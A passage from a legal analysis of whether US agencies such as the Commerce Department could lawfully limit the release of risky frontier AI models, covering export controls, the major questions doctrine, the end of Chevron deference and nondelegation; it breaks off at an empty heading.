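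Critics with very different politics have objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden, according to Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only tech companies can read it.

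The Center for American Progress also sees a stark contradiction between the executive order, which promised no mandatory licensing, and the letter that followed ten days later, but the legal conflict is smaller. The order says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorize licensing. It leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, so Commerce could still use export law. A developer also could not sue to enforce the promise, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

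Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The critics worry more about favoritism, and they have some reason to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

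### Whether the government chose a level of risk

Because § 744.22 depends on whether a risk is "unacceptable", Lutnick must have considered the risk from Fable 5 too high on June 12 and low enough on June 30. Between those dates, Anthropic trained a better safety classifier, a filter that it said blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the 99% figure only measures how often the filter stops one technique. Commerce gave no public estimate of how likely a foreign intelligence service was to cause serious damage, either before or after the fix.

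A consistent level of acceptable risk is also hard to infer from Commerce's actions. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results of the jailbreak, and Commerce left those models on the market. Officials may have had classified evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous. If they did not, they accepted a risk from those models that they rejected from Fable 5. In August a group of senators asked what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office.

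The executive order did not set a risk tolerance either. It set a classified capability threshold that covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pandemic virus would not cross it unless it was also good at hacking. A model that crosses the threshold only becomes eligible for early government access, and the developer may still release it.

Export law would give Commerce a poor basis for the example rule. It can stop a transaction, unlike the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, and the phrase "unacceptable risk" seems to allow a numerical limit. But the risk in § 744.22 is that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, while the example rule concerns a million American deaths from any cause, including an accident at a Virginia data center that involves no foreigner. Like IEEPA, export law would also let a developer keep selling a dangerous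 model to Americans. Lutnick's letter cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell who they were, and a company with good identity checks could have obeyed the letter while serving every American customer.

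## When Congress must grant a power clearly

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a possible reading of a broad word. For example, the Commerce Department might claim that the word "allocate" in Title I of the Defense Production Act lets it ban the release of a dangerous model. It would probably lose even if a judge agreed that the word could be stretched to cover such a ban.

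Justice Brett Kavanaugh traces the major questions doctrine to the Benzene case of 1980, though the Supreme Court did not adopt it by name until 2022. The latest major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which six justices held on February 20, 2026, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. The justices wrote seven opinions, reviewing most of the earlier cases and disagreeing about what those cases had established.

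### What makes a question major

The cases all involve a lot of money or a lot of people, and the government lost the three described here. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Secretary of Education tried to cancel $430 billion of student debt under a law that let the Secretary "waive or modify" the rules of loan programs in an emergency. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted evictions during the pandemic, with an economic impact of nearly $50 billion. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule, which applied to 84 million Americans.

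The Court has never set a minimum level of significance above which Congress must grant a power clearly. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued that either political significance or billions of dollars in private costs should be enough. Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, objects in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* that $2 billion is a modest sum in an economy of more than $30 trillion. A threshold that low would cover a good deal of routine regulation.

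The justices are also suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old law. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration wanted to regulate tobacco. It already had power over drugs, which Congress had defined to include almost any non-food product designed to change how the body works. Nicotine fits that definition easily. But the FDA had repeatedly told the public that it had no authority over tobacco, and the Court held it to that earlier position.

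The Supreme Court similarly limited the EPA's power in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), after the agency tried to bring greenhouse gases into the Clean Air Act's permit programs. So many buildings emit these gases that the EPA would have gained power over millions of small sources, including offices, apartment blocks, schools and churches. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court is skeptical when an agency claims to find "an unheralded power to regulate a significant portion of the American economy" in a long-standing law.

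Sometimes a provision seems too minor to grant the power an agency claims. The justices often say that Congress does not "hide elephants" in "mouseholes". *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a Clean Air Act provision that allowed the EPA to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The EPA chose a system that would have pushed the country away from coal, at a cost of billions of dollars. The Court called the provision a "previously little-used backwater" of the statute. The Court also counted it against the EPA that Congress had considered similar programs several times and declined to enact them.

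### What counts as clear authorization

Congress does not have to name the specific power it grants. The best evidence is *Biden v. Missouri*, decided the same day in 2022 as the OSHA case. The Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health-care workers under a statute that authorized safety requirements for health-care facilities in general terms and never mentioned vaccines. States commonly required these workers to be vaccinated, and the federal government regularly made them take other precautions. OSHA, by contrast, had never issued a public health rule of that breadth in its half century.

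Kavanaugh draws from the cases four things judges should consider: whether people would have understood the law to include the power when Congress passed it, how the executive branch has read the law since, whether the power suits the agency's mission, and whether the wording is oblique. Gorsuch has used much the same list, but only as clues that can't settle a case by themselves. He thinks wording can be too general as well as too obscure. The CDC's power to make regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease was neither hidden nor minor, and the Court did not question that stopping evictions would slow the virus. The CDC still lost because it was a health agency regulating housing.

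A less obvious disagreement is about when a power's novelty matters. Sarinsky reads most of the justices as saying that the doctrine applies only when the power is new, would transform the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. Kavanaugh treats significance as enough to trigger the doctrine, and considers novelty when deciding whether Congress spoke clearly. If an expensive rule fell within an agency's usual line of work, a court following Sarinsky's reading would interpret the statute in the ordinary way. Kavanaugh would still require clear authorization, though he would often find it in the agency's track record.

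### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. The government argued that these two words, 16 words apart in the statute, let him tax imports from any country, at any rate, for any length of time. President Trump imposed a tariff of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. The government said the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion and could lead to trade agreements worth $15 trillion. Chief Justice John Roberts cited those figures against the government, noting that they were far larger than the $430 billion in the student debt case.

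Roberts found it significant that no President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in nearly 50 years. He added that when Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate or the duration. The government argued that emergency laws should be read more broadly. Roberts replied that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine" and that the Court had already rejected the government's argument in the student debt case.

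Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the passages that relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by reading the sentence in context. The sentence pairs nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with 11 objects, such as "transfer" and "importation". Kagan counted 99 combinations and pointed out that none of the 98 not in dispute lets the President raise revenue. Jackson also relied on congressional committee reports, which described a power to freeze or control foreign property.

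Gorsuch and Barrett agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but disagreed about the doctrine's purpose. In the student debt case, Barrett had explained it with the example of a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The children have fun, but common sense suggests that the parent did not authorize the trip. Barrett thinks judges should read statutes with the same sort of common sense, which includes expecting Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself.

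Gorsuch replied that common sense gives this answer only because the babysitter is using someone else's authority. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might have been fine. Gorsuch thinks the doctrine protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws, so judges should insist on clear words even when the executive has a strong argument from the text. Barrett thinks courts should not prefer an inferior reading to keep power with Congress. If a statute's most natural reading favored the agency but left some doubt, Gorsuch would probably rule against the agency and Barrett for it.

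Kavanaugh dissented, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought Congress had authorized tariffs clearly enough, since President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971 and a court had upheld it under an older law with the same wording. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives the President broad discretion. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), for example, the Court let the military detain an American who had fought with the Taliban, even though Congress had authorized "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks without mentioning detention.

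Chief Justice Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine in the case of tariffs, because the Constitution gives only Congress the power to impose them in peacetime. He said much less about other foreign affairs powers. Justice Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the President has some constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces.

### What is left of the doctrine

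Sarinsky believes a fairly confined doctrine survives. By his count, at least five justices would apply it only to powers that are new, transformative and highly significant, and at least five would use it to find the best reading of a statute, without requiring extra clarity. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, thinks the doctrine has weakened. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, he notes that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts would have decided the case differently without it. Levin considers Barrett's support for the doctrine nominal at best because she now presents it as ordinary interpretation.

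Levin is right that Kagan reached the same result in the tariff case with ordinary tools of statutory interpretation, but this offers little reassurance to an agency planning a domestic rule. The three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs, and Kavanaugh, one of the three, described himself as a strong proponent of the major questions doctrine everywhere else. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, six justices accept some version of the doctrine for domestic regulation. Sarinsky's count of votes for a narrow trigger is also questionable, because it includes Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who would rather not use the doctrine at all.

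### The example rule

Under the example rule, Commerce would decide whether the country's most capable AI models could go on sale, which is a significant power by almost any measure. Commerce might reply that the rule would cost very little if every developer's estimate came in below the limit, but Roberts considered both the tariffs themselves and how far the President's claimed power could reach. If Commerce can set the limit at 1 in 100,000 this year, it can set it at 1 in a billion next year, and perhaps no developer could show that its model met it.

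The power would also be new. Since 1950 the government has used Title I to steer scarce goods, not to license products. Opponents would probably also cite Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order is weaker evidence than the FDA's statements about tobacco, because President Trump did not deny that other laws might allow licensing.

Commerce's case is stronger on the importance of the provision, because Title I is a central part of a major statute. Its case is weaker on the wording, because "allocate" is a general word, and the CDC and the Secretary of Education both lost when they relied on general words.

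Whether the rule suits Commerce's mission is a close question. The department has expertise, because its AI testing unit, CAISI, evaluates frontier models. But Kavanaugh's test covers the mission Congress assigned as well as the agency's skills, and Congress wrote Title I to keep the military and essential industries supplied, which is different from protecting the public from a product.

Opponents would have less evidence of rejection by Congress than there was in *West Virginia*. They could cite the House committee's vote to limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A committee vote on an unfinished bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1950, though it suggests that lawmakers are not trying to expand the power.

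Together, these considerations mean the rule would very likely fail before Roberts and Gorsuch, and probably before Barrett too. Kagan's approach to the tariffs would also hurt Commerce, even though she read broad wording generously in the cases on coal plants and student debt. The main powers in Title I let the government direct goods and services to where the nation needs them. A power to keep a product from everyone because it is dangerous would be as out of place there as a power to tax was in IEEPA.

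Commerce would still need a clear grant of power from Congress if developers set their own risk tolerances but could not release a model until Commerce approved them, because it would be claiming a veto over the industry. It could publish a recommended limit without such a grant, because it would not be claiming any power to compel.

### Whether national security is different

Suppose Commerce used export law to impose a narrower rule, requiring developers to get a license before sending a frontier model's weights abroad. Commerce would refuse the license if it estimated more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a foreign intelligence service would use the model to kill a million Americans.

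This rule has a much better chance. Its economic effect would be smaller because the developer could still sell access to the model in the United States. Commerce has licensed exports of sensitive technology for decades, and its control list briefly included model weights in 2025. Its export bureau routinely decides what foreign militaries may obtain. Only the numerical probability would be really new, and using one is a way of exercising an existing power.

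Commerce would still need to find its standard in the statute. The phrase "unacceptable risk" comes from Commerce's own regulation, which cannot substitute for clear authorization from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act's wording on emerging technology fits the weights of a model with military uses reasonably well.

The votes in the tariff case also favor the narrower rule. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who did not rely on it at all. He concluded that the question was at least open. Gorsuch would first ask whether the President has any independent constitutional power over the export of model weights, which is not obvious because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Still, the Commerce Department would need only five votes, so it could win without Gorsuch's.

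It could lose that advantage by overreaching. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world and ended up cutting off Americans too. A judge who applied the doctrine would notice that the letter lacked precedent and had consequences within the United States.

The government might then argue that the example rule deserves the same treatment, because the Defense Production Act is a national defense statute and a model that could kill a million people is a national security concern. This argument has some force, particularly if Commerce feared an attack by a foreign state. Kavanaugh even accepts in his opinion that most foreign affairs measures have significant domestic effects.

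But Kavanaugh's exception is for foreign affairs, and he emphasized that the tariffs applied to imports, not to goods made in America. The example rule would apply to an American company selling to American customers, even if the only danger was an accident in Virginia. Gorsuch also pointed out that many problems have an international side. Climate change could cause mass migration and state collapse, and COVID-19 was a global pandemic, yet the Court applied the doctrine to the EPA's coal plan and OSHA's vaccine rule. Those cases would be hard to explain if a serious threat to the nation were enough to avoid the doctrine.

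*Hamdi* does not help much either. Title I uses a phrase similar to the one in that case, allowing allocations that are "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. But the justices who upheld the detention said that capturing enemy fighters had always been part of waging war, and Commerce has no comparable tradition of setting safety limits for commercial products under the Act.

### New dangers in an agency's own field

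A different reply, which Kagan made in her dissent in *West Virginia*, is that Congress gives agencies broad powers because it cannot predict every danger. She wrote that legislators often know they lack the expertise to regulate well, and that they cannot easily anticipate how circumstances will change. Nobody in 1950 could have written a law about frontier models, so it seems unfair to fault Commerce for relying on a law from that year that does not mention them.

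Gorsuch accepts that no statute can foresee everything, but worries that the President will benefit from the gaps. Once a court has read a doubtful law in the President's favor, Congress may find it almost impossible to take the power back, because the President can veto the repeal. This is a serious objection to a permanent limit on AI risk, but it is less persuasive when waiting for Congress could itself be catastrophic. However, the doctrine has no exception for a danger that arrives faster than Congress can legislate.

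The two vaccine cases show how far an agency can use an old, general law to address a new danger. Both agencies faced the same new virus, and its newness did not decide either case. The health department won because it was protecting patients in facilities whose safety it already regulated. OSHA lost because it was using a law about workplaces to address a risk that people face everywhere.

By that reasoning, agencies could probably set risk limits for AI within the fields they already regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration could decide how often an AI system that flies an airliner may fail catastrophically, since it already decides this for other aircraft systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could do something similar for AI that controls a reactor. Those limits would be useful, but together they would not cover as much as the example rule. A general-purpose model could help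 someone design a virus without being used in an airplane or a reactor, and no agency has frontier models as its field.

### How the EPA disclaimed its own power

Companies and states normally raise the major questions doctrine against an agency, but in 2026 the EPA used it to argue against its own authority. The Supreme Court had held in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and in 2009 the EPA formally found that they endanger public health and welfare. All of the EPA's greenhouse-gas standards for new vehicles depended on that endangerment finding. The agency repealed both the finding and the standards on February 12, 2026. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the repeal the largest deregulatory action in US history.

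The EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025 partly on scientific grounds, but it left those out of the final rule. It argued that section 202(a)(1) of the Act, which covers new vehicles, does not empower it to address global climate change. According to JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*, the agency relied on *West Virginia* and *Utility Air* to argue that Congress had not clearly authorized it to settle so large a question. The EPA's summary of the rule says the doctrine corroborates its reading of the statute, so the agency evidently expects to win on the text even if judges don't think the doctrine applies. The EPA also says that vehicle standards make no material difference to the harms it identified in 2009.

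The first challenge reached the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, and dozens of other parties joined in the following weeks. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for arguments on the merits, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). On July 29 about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that the EPA had based its claim about vehicle standards on a new analysis with undisclosed data and methods, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton, who supports the repeal, accuses them of stalling. By mid-August the court had not decided the pending motions or scheduled the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). It does not seem to have ruled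 on the merits by early December.

The case matters for AI because an agency's finding that it lacks a power can outlast the administration that makes it. If the EPA had repealed the standards only because it doubted the science, a later administration could have restored them with new evidence, but it will need a new statute if the courts agree that Congress never granted the power. The doctrine is also lopsided. The EPA would need clear authorization to claim a power but did not need it to give one up, even though the repeal was at least as significant as many of the rules the Court has struck down.

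When an agency says it lacks a power, that statement can be used against it later, even if no court has ruled on the question. The FDA's earlier statements that it had no authority to regulate tobacco helped defeat it in the Supreme Court in 2000. If Commerce announced that none of its present powers let it limit the risk from frontier models, a developer could cite that announcement years later against an administration that claimed such a power.

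## Reading statutory words about risk without Chevron

If Congress passed a law that clearly gave Commerce power over frontier models, the law would probably use a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" rather than a number. Someone would then have to decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a million deaths is unreasonable. Before June 2024, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would usually have left that decision to the agency. Whether the agency gets to decide now depends much more on how Congress words the law.

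### What the Supreme Court changed

The older approach came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. The EPA treated a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court upheld this reading using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if so, it enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

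The U.S. Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide legal questions for themselves. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an ambiguous statute does not necessarily give an agency the power to interpret it, since Congress may have failed to consider the question. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and no other reading is permissible.

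Courts still give weight to an agency's view to the extent that it persuades them. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges give more weight to an interpretation that is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Roberts added that an agency's reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), for example, the Court upheld a rule that applied a 1968 gun law to kits of gun parts. The firearms bureau had long read the law to cover some unfinished parts, which helped the government's case. Commerce could offer a court its technical knowledge of AI, but it has no comparable history of interpreting a law on AI catastrophe.

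### Discretion that Congress can still give

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. Congress may tell an agency to define a term. One of Roberts's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. Congress may also ask an agency to fill in the details of a program, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far the agency's discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, but does not choose the policy.

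Federal agencies must write a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts decide what "detailed" means, while the agency mostly decides which details a particular report needs, because that depends on the facts. By the same reasoning, courts would decide what "unreasonable risk" means, and Commerce would mostly decide whether a particular model posed one.

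The Court has not fully settled where the meaning of a word ends and its application begins. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*, the gas industry asked the justices whether courts may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts. The Court did not answer the question, because it vacated the ruling below in June 2026 after the government conceded an error. Three months earlier, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the justices unanimously required deference to immigration officials on whether undisputed facts amounted to "persecution". They relied on the immigration statute's rules for judicial review, which suggests Congress could write similar deference into an AI law.

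Roberts also kept earlier holdings that relied on Chevron in force. This helps established regulators more than it would help Commerce, because no court ever upheld an AI risk limit under Chevron. The earlier holdings could matter for AI if Congress borrowed a phrase from an older law. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) describes a disagreement among appeals courts over whether those holdings preserve only the specific agency action or also the reading of the statute behind it. In 2025 a Sixth Circuit majority took the broader view. Judge Raymond Kethledge objected that this would keep Chevron in effect indefinitely for any statute the Supreme Court had ever found ambiguous under it. The Supreme Court vacated the decision in January 2026 because the case was moot, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

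### "Prevent unreasonable risk of catastrophe"

Three hypothetical clauses show how much the wording matters. The first directs the Commerce Department to issue rules to "prevent unreasonable risk of catastrophe" from frontier models.

A judge would settle several legal questions before anyone considered the number. These include whether an event that kills 50 people is a catastrophe, whether a model's benefits can make a risk reasonable, and whether the law covers a model that a developer uses only internally. Judges can find a lot of meaning in loose words. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission raise "sufficient" money to subsidize phone and internet service. The majority read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum on what the agency could collect. "Unreasonable" might likewise stop Commerce both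 from accepting too much risk and from insisting on none.

However, ordinary legal tools would not help a judge choose between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50,000, so Commerce would probably choose the number, within limits set by the court. But Commerce might not keep that power. Roberts gives "reasonable" as an example of a flexible word, but the Sixth Circuit pointed out in *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024) that the statutes he cited also contain words expressly empowering the agency to use its judgment. A court that insisted on such words could decide for itself whether a risk was unreasonable. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) predicts that judges will disagree about which reading of a statute is best, so two courts might reach different answers.

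Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, would give less weight to the word "unreasonable" than to the words that grant the rulemaking power. They think courts should show restraint when Congress gives an agency specific authority to make a rule, and should use their own judgment when the agency relies on a general power to carry out a statute. On their approach, courts would review Commerce's rules with more restraint if the law told Commerce to write rules against unreasonable risk than if it banned unreasonable risk and gave Commerce general rulemaking power.

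A court may reject an agency's number even when the statute uses a flexible word. Congress required certain card swipe fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of a transaction, and the Federal Reserve capped them at 21 cents. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to defer to the Fed and struck down the cap, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned against Chevron. Commerce's number would be vulnerable in the same way if Commerce had misread the law governing how to choose it.

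### "As the Secretary determines necessary for public safety"

A law that let Commerce restrict frontier models "as the Secretary determines necessary for public safety" would remove much of this doubt, because it would leave the acceptable level of risk to the Secretary. Roberts cited a very similar provision, which directs the EPA to regulate power plants if its Administrator finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". A later Commerce Secretary could choose a different level of risk. A judge would still ask whether the restriction concerned public safety and whether the Secretary had explained it adequately.

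Such wording can be enough for a court to uphold a rule without Chevron. In July 2025, after the companion case to *Loper Bright* returned to a trial court in Rhode Island, the judge upheld the fishing rule again, this time without Chevron. The judge found that the fisheries statute, which allows "necessary and appropriate" conservation measures, gave the agency a large degree of discretion. The companies have appealed. Mulvey, who has represented the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, and Pepson warn that courts may be confusing whether the statute allows a measure at all with whether the agency chose it sensibly.

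The Secretary's discretion would have limits. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Supreme Court in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026) rejected the Sentencing Commission's view of what counts as an "extraordinary and compelling" reason to release a prisoner early. The CDC's defeat over evictions is a more serious warning. Adler's *The Delegation Doctrine* notes that the statute in that case allowed such regulations as "in [the Surgeon General's] judgment are necessary", which is almost the wording of this clause. A law specifically about frontier models would avoid the CDC's problem of using a disease law to regulate housing, but such an open clause would raise a separate constitutional question about how much power Congress may delegate.

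### "Promote safe AI"

A statute that only told Commerce to "promote safe AI" would leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Commerce could fund safety research, publish testing methods or recommend a risk tolerance, but a court would almost certainly not read "promote" as a power to forbid a model's release. Under Chevron, Commerce might have argued that Congress's silence about enforcement left a gap for the agency to fill. Justice Gorsuch is openly skeptical of such arguments. At an October 2026 hearing in *Beaird v. United States*, a sentencing case, he asked how anyone could defend treating silence as a delegation.

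If the law also let Commerce make any rules needed to carry it out, Commerce would have a better case for binding developers. But a judge would probably decide what "safe" means, and Commerce's view would receive only *Skidmore* weight. A panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that a general rulemaking grant does not by itself trigger deference.

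### How agencies have fared

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013.

The results in the newer cases varied greatly with how the court treated the statutory words:

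| How the court treated the words | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled their meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Their meaning was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| They gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| They were ambiguous, and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |

The 89% figure seems encouraging for a clause that names the Secretary as the decision-maker, but it comes from only 18 cases, and a judge may be more willing to find discretion when the agency's position already looks sensible. Some of the 91 cases concerned terms such as "crime of child abuse", which have little in common with a limit on an entire industry. Skidmore does not seem to have helped agencies much. In the last group, agencies won eight of the 15 cases in which courts considered the Skidmore factors, about the same share as in the whole group.

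The fall from 71% to 57% is also hard to interpret. *Deference Realities* (2026), which analyzes about 500,000 published federal appellate cases, warns against drawing simple conclusions from agencies' win rates. Companies may now challenge rules they would once have accepted, while agencies may avoid rules they expect courts to strike down. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) reports that a Justice Department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department defends agencies in court, so it has reason to sound confident, but 57% is still a majority. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) takes the lower win rate as a sign that judges are doing what the Supreme Court asked.

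In October, Goodwin and Holm's organization, the Center for Progressive Reform, published a second analysis of 83 cases. Republican judges reviewing a Democratic administration's reading called the statute unambiguous in 12 of 39 cases, while Democratic judges reviewing a Republican administration's reading did so in two of 12. Mulvey objected that the sample was too small to support claims about judicial activism, a fair criticism, particularly of the group of 12. Still, a developer challenging Commerce's number would want a judge who considered the statute unambiguous, and the choice of judge might matter.

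### Facts, policy and frozen definitions

Some lawyers think the end of Chevron matters little when the dispute is about facts or policy. The law professor Adrian Vermeule argued on the day of the decision that its passages on discretion merely reframed Chevron. Hickman and Wildermuth think more than the rhetoric changed, but several courts have reached the same results without deference that they had reached with it. In 2025, for instance, the D.C. Circuit again upheld an energy regulator's reading of a 1978 law on electric utilities.

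For AI, this view is at least half right. If a developer and Commerce estimate a model's risk differently, their disagreement is factual, and judges usually defer to an agency's scientific judgments. The end of Chevron matters more to questions that must be settled before estimating risk, such as which harms count and whether Commerce must consider a model's benefits.

The end of Chevron matters even less to the example rule if Commerce relies on the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court had already stopped applying Chevron to questions of great economic and political significance, so Commerce could not have counted on deference for its claim that "allocate" includes a ban. The Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate" might give the government discretion over the conditions of an allocation, but only if a court first accepted that claim.

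The ruling could also freeze definitions in a field that changes every few months. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the end of Chevron among the obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly. Under Chevron, an agency could change its reading of an ambiguous term repeatedly, as long as each reading was permissible. Roberts regarded that as a defect, because agencies could change course without authority from Congress. If a court now decided that "frontier model" in a statute meant a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, Commerce could not reinterpret the term when a more efficient and equally dangerous model fell below that threshold. Changing its reading could also count against Commerce, since some courts have used an agency's inconsistency as a reason to reject its interpretation.

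The worry is reasonable for technical terms but weaker for general ones. A word can keep its meaning while applying to new things, as when the Court applied the 1968 gun law to gun kits. Similarly, "unreasonable risk" could mean the same thing in 2036 as in 2026 even if better safeguards had made a stricter limit reasonable.

Congress could avoid much of the problem with technical terms by telling Commerce to define them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI similarly instructed Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. In a statute, that instruction would be an express grant of the kind Roberts described. Commerce could then revise the definition as models changed, without persuading a court that the statute had always meant the new definition.

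## Whether Congress may hand over the choice, and to whom

If Congress explicitly told the Commerce Secretary to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, the major questions doctrine would no longer be much of an obstacle. A developer could still argue that Congress had no right to pass the decision on. Article I of the Constitution gives "all" federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from transferring that power to anyone else.

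### From the New Deal to a health standard without a number

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutory provisions for giving the executive branch too much legislative power, both in 1935 and both from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. The provision in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, but Congress had not said when or why he should do so. The provision in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him approve industry-wide "codes of fair competition," often drafted by trade groups, with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy.

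A statute that lets an official make the choice is constitutional only if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test comes from a 1928 tariff case, and the Supreme Court (2025) restated it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and judges and the public must be able to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must also give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency can define "country grain elevator" with very little guidance, but it needs more to make rules that affect the entire national economy.

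*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is the most useful precedent for a risk limit, because Congress had required a health standard without specifying a number. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. The EPA had found no level of ozone that was certainly harmless, so any standard above zero would allow some risk of harm. An appeals court thought the agency had no principle for choosing among levels and gave it a chance to develop one.

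Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, rejected that solution. If Congress has given away legislative power, an agency cannot fix the problem by limiting itself, because choosing the limits would be another use of that power. But he found the statute constitutional. He read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. He compared the Act to a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

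Under *Whitman*, Congress clearly doesn't have to write the 1 in 100,000 figure into a statute before Commerce can adopt the example rule. But if the statute gave Commerce no guidance on how to choose a figure, Commerce could not fix that defect by publishing sensible criteria of its own.

### Rehnquist's objection

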